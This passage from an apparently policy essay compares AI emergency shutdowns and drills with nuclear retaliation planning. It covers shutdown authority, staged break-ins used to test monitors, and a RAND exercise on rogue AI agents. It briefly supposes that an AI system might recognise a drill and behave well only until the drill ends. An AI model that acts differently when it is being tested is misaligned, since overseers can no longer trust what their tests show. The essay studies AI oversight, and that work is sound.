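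Cooperation between governments would be harder still. In April 1958 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, asked Eisenhower for an agreed procedure for deciding on nuclear retaliation. Robert Fearey, a State Department official, thought there would be no time to consult once bombs were falling, but that there "might be time" if sensors detected an incoming attack. Although they were close allies discussing a single question, the two governments eventually accepted that they would have to decide in the light of circumstances. According to Vermeer, shutting down internet traffic worldwide would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Gruetzemacher writes that no country could manage a widespread emergency without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty, and he lists his framework's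 failure to discuss this as a major limitation.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, says lawmakers have not settled who would order an AI shutdown, what it would cover or when it would be justified. The answers should depend on the size of the response. Firing a nuclear weapon was so dangerous that very few people could be given the authority, but pausing one AI system does so little harm that many engineers should be able to do it, as long as restarting it requires someone more senior. The case for giving authority in advance is therefore stronger for these engineers than it was for generals. The nuclear comparison holds for the largest responses, where a mistake could cut off hospitals in several countries, and the people in charge need to agree on a procedure before the emergency. Vermeer similarly argues that partners who had already coordinated could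 use local and regional measures instead of one drastic American action.

RAND has started to rehearse the government's part in an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers and recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### Practice

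Nobody has ever carried out a nuclear response plan. Officers learned about the sensors and computers from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but serious false alarms came only a few times in a bad year. Companies that run AI systems get far more practice. Anthropic's researchers examine about 50 cases every week, and each is a chance to find out whether the alarm was correct.

Companies can also stage AI emergencies, whereas nobody could have fired hundreds of Minuteman missiles to test launch on warning. If a company plants 300 fake break-ins and its monitors catch every one, it can be about 95% confident that the monitors miss fewer than one in 100 break-ins of that kind. It could also stage shutdowns and measure how long each took.

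OpenAI has shown how quickly a company can change its rules. It announced the 30-minute rule within a month of linking its agents to the July break-in. It introduced stricter monitoring of Astra within 11 days of finding, on 7 August, that the model might have critical hacking abilities. By contrast, American officials needed years to change the emergency orders under which the United States would have attacked China along with the Soviet Union.

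Other industries have long relied on frequent practice. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI shutdowns to the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. These systems are widely used and standardised. A chemical plant is probably a better model than a missile silo for small, frequent AI alarms.

But practice has limits. AI changes much faster than missiles did, so a company may learn to monitor a model just as it replaces that model. An AI system that recognised a drill might behave well until the drill was over. Drills can also cause emergencies, as when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens.

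The responses at the bottom of the table are as hard to practise as a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks the damage from an electromagnetic pulse is probably unknowable unless somebody sets one off, and no government will switch off the internet as a test. Planners would have to rely on calculation and guesswork for these responses, as the SIOP's planners did, and their estimates would deserve about as little trust as those behind the SIOP.

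Some shutdowns fall between these extremes, where a company could rehearse them but might choose not to. Turning off a popular model for an hour would annoy customers, and the company might prefer not to discover that its off switch fails. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises recent proposals in California and Congress for assuming that someone will recognise a catastrophe in time, and asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to verify compliance after an emergency order, but it would not require a drill before the first order.
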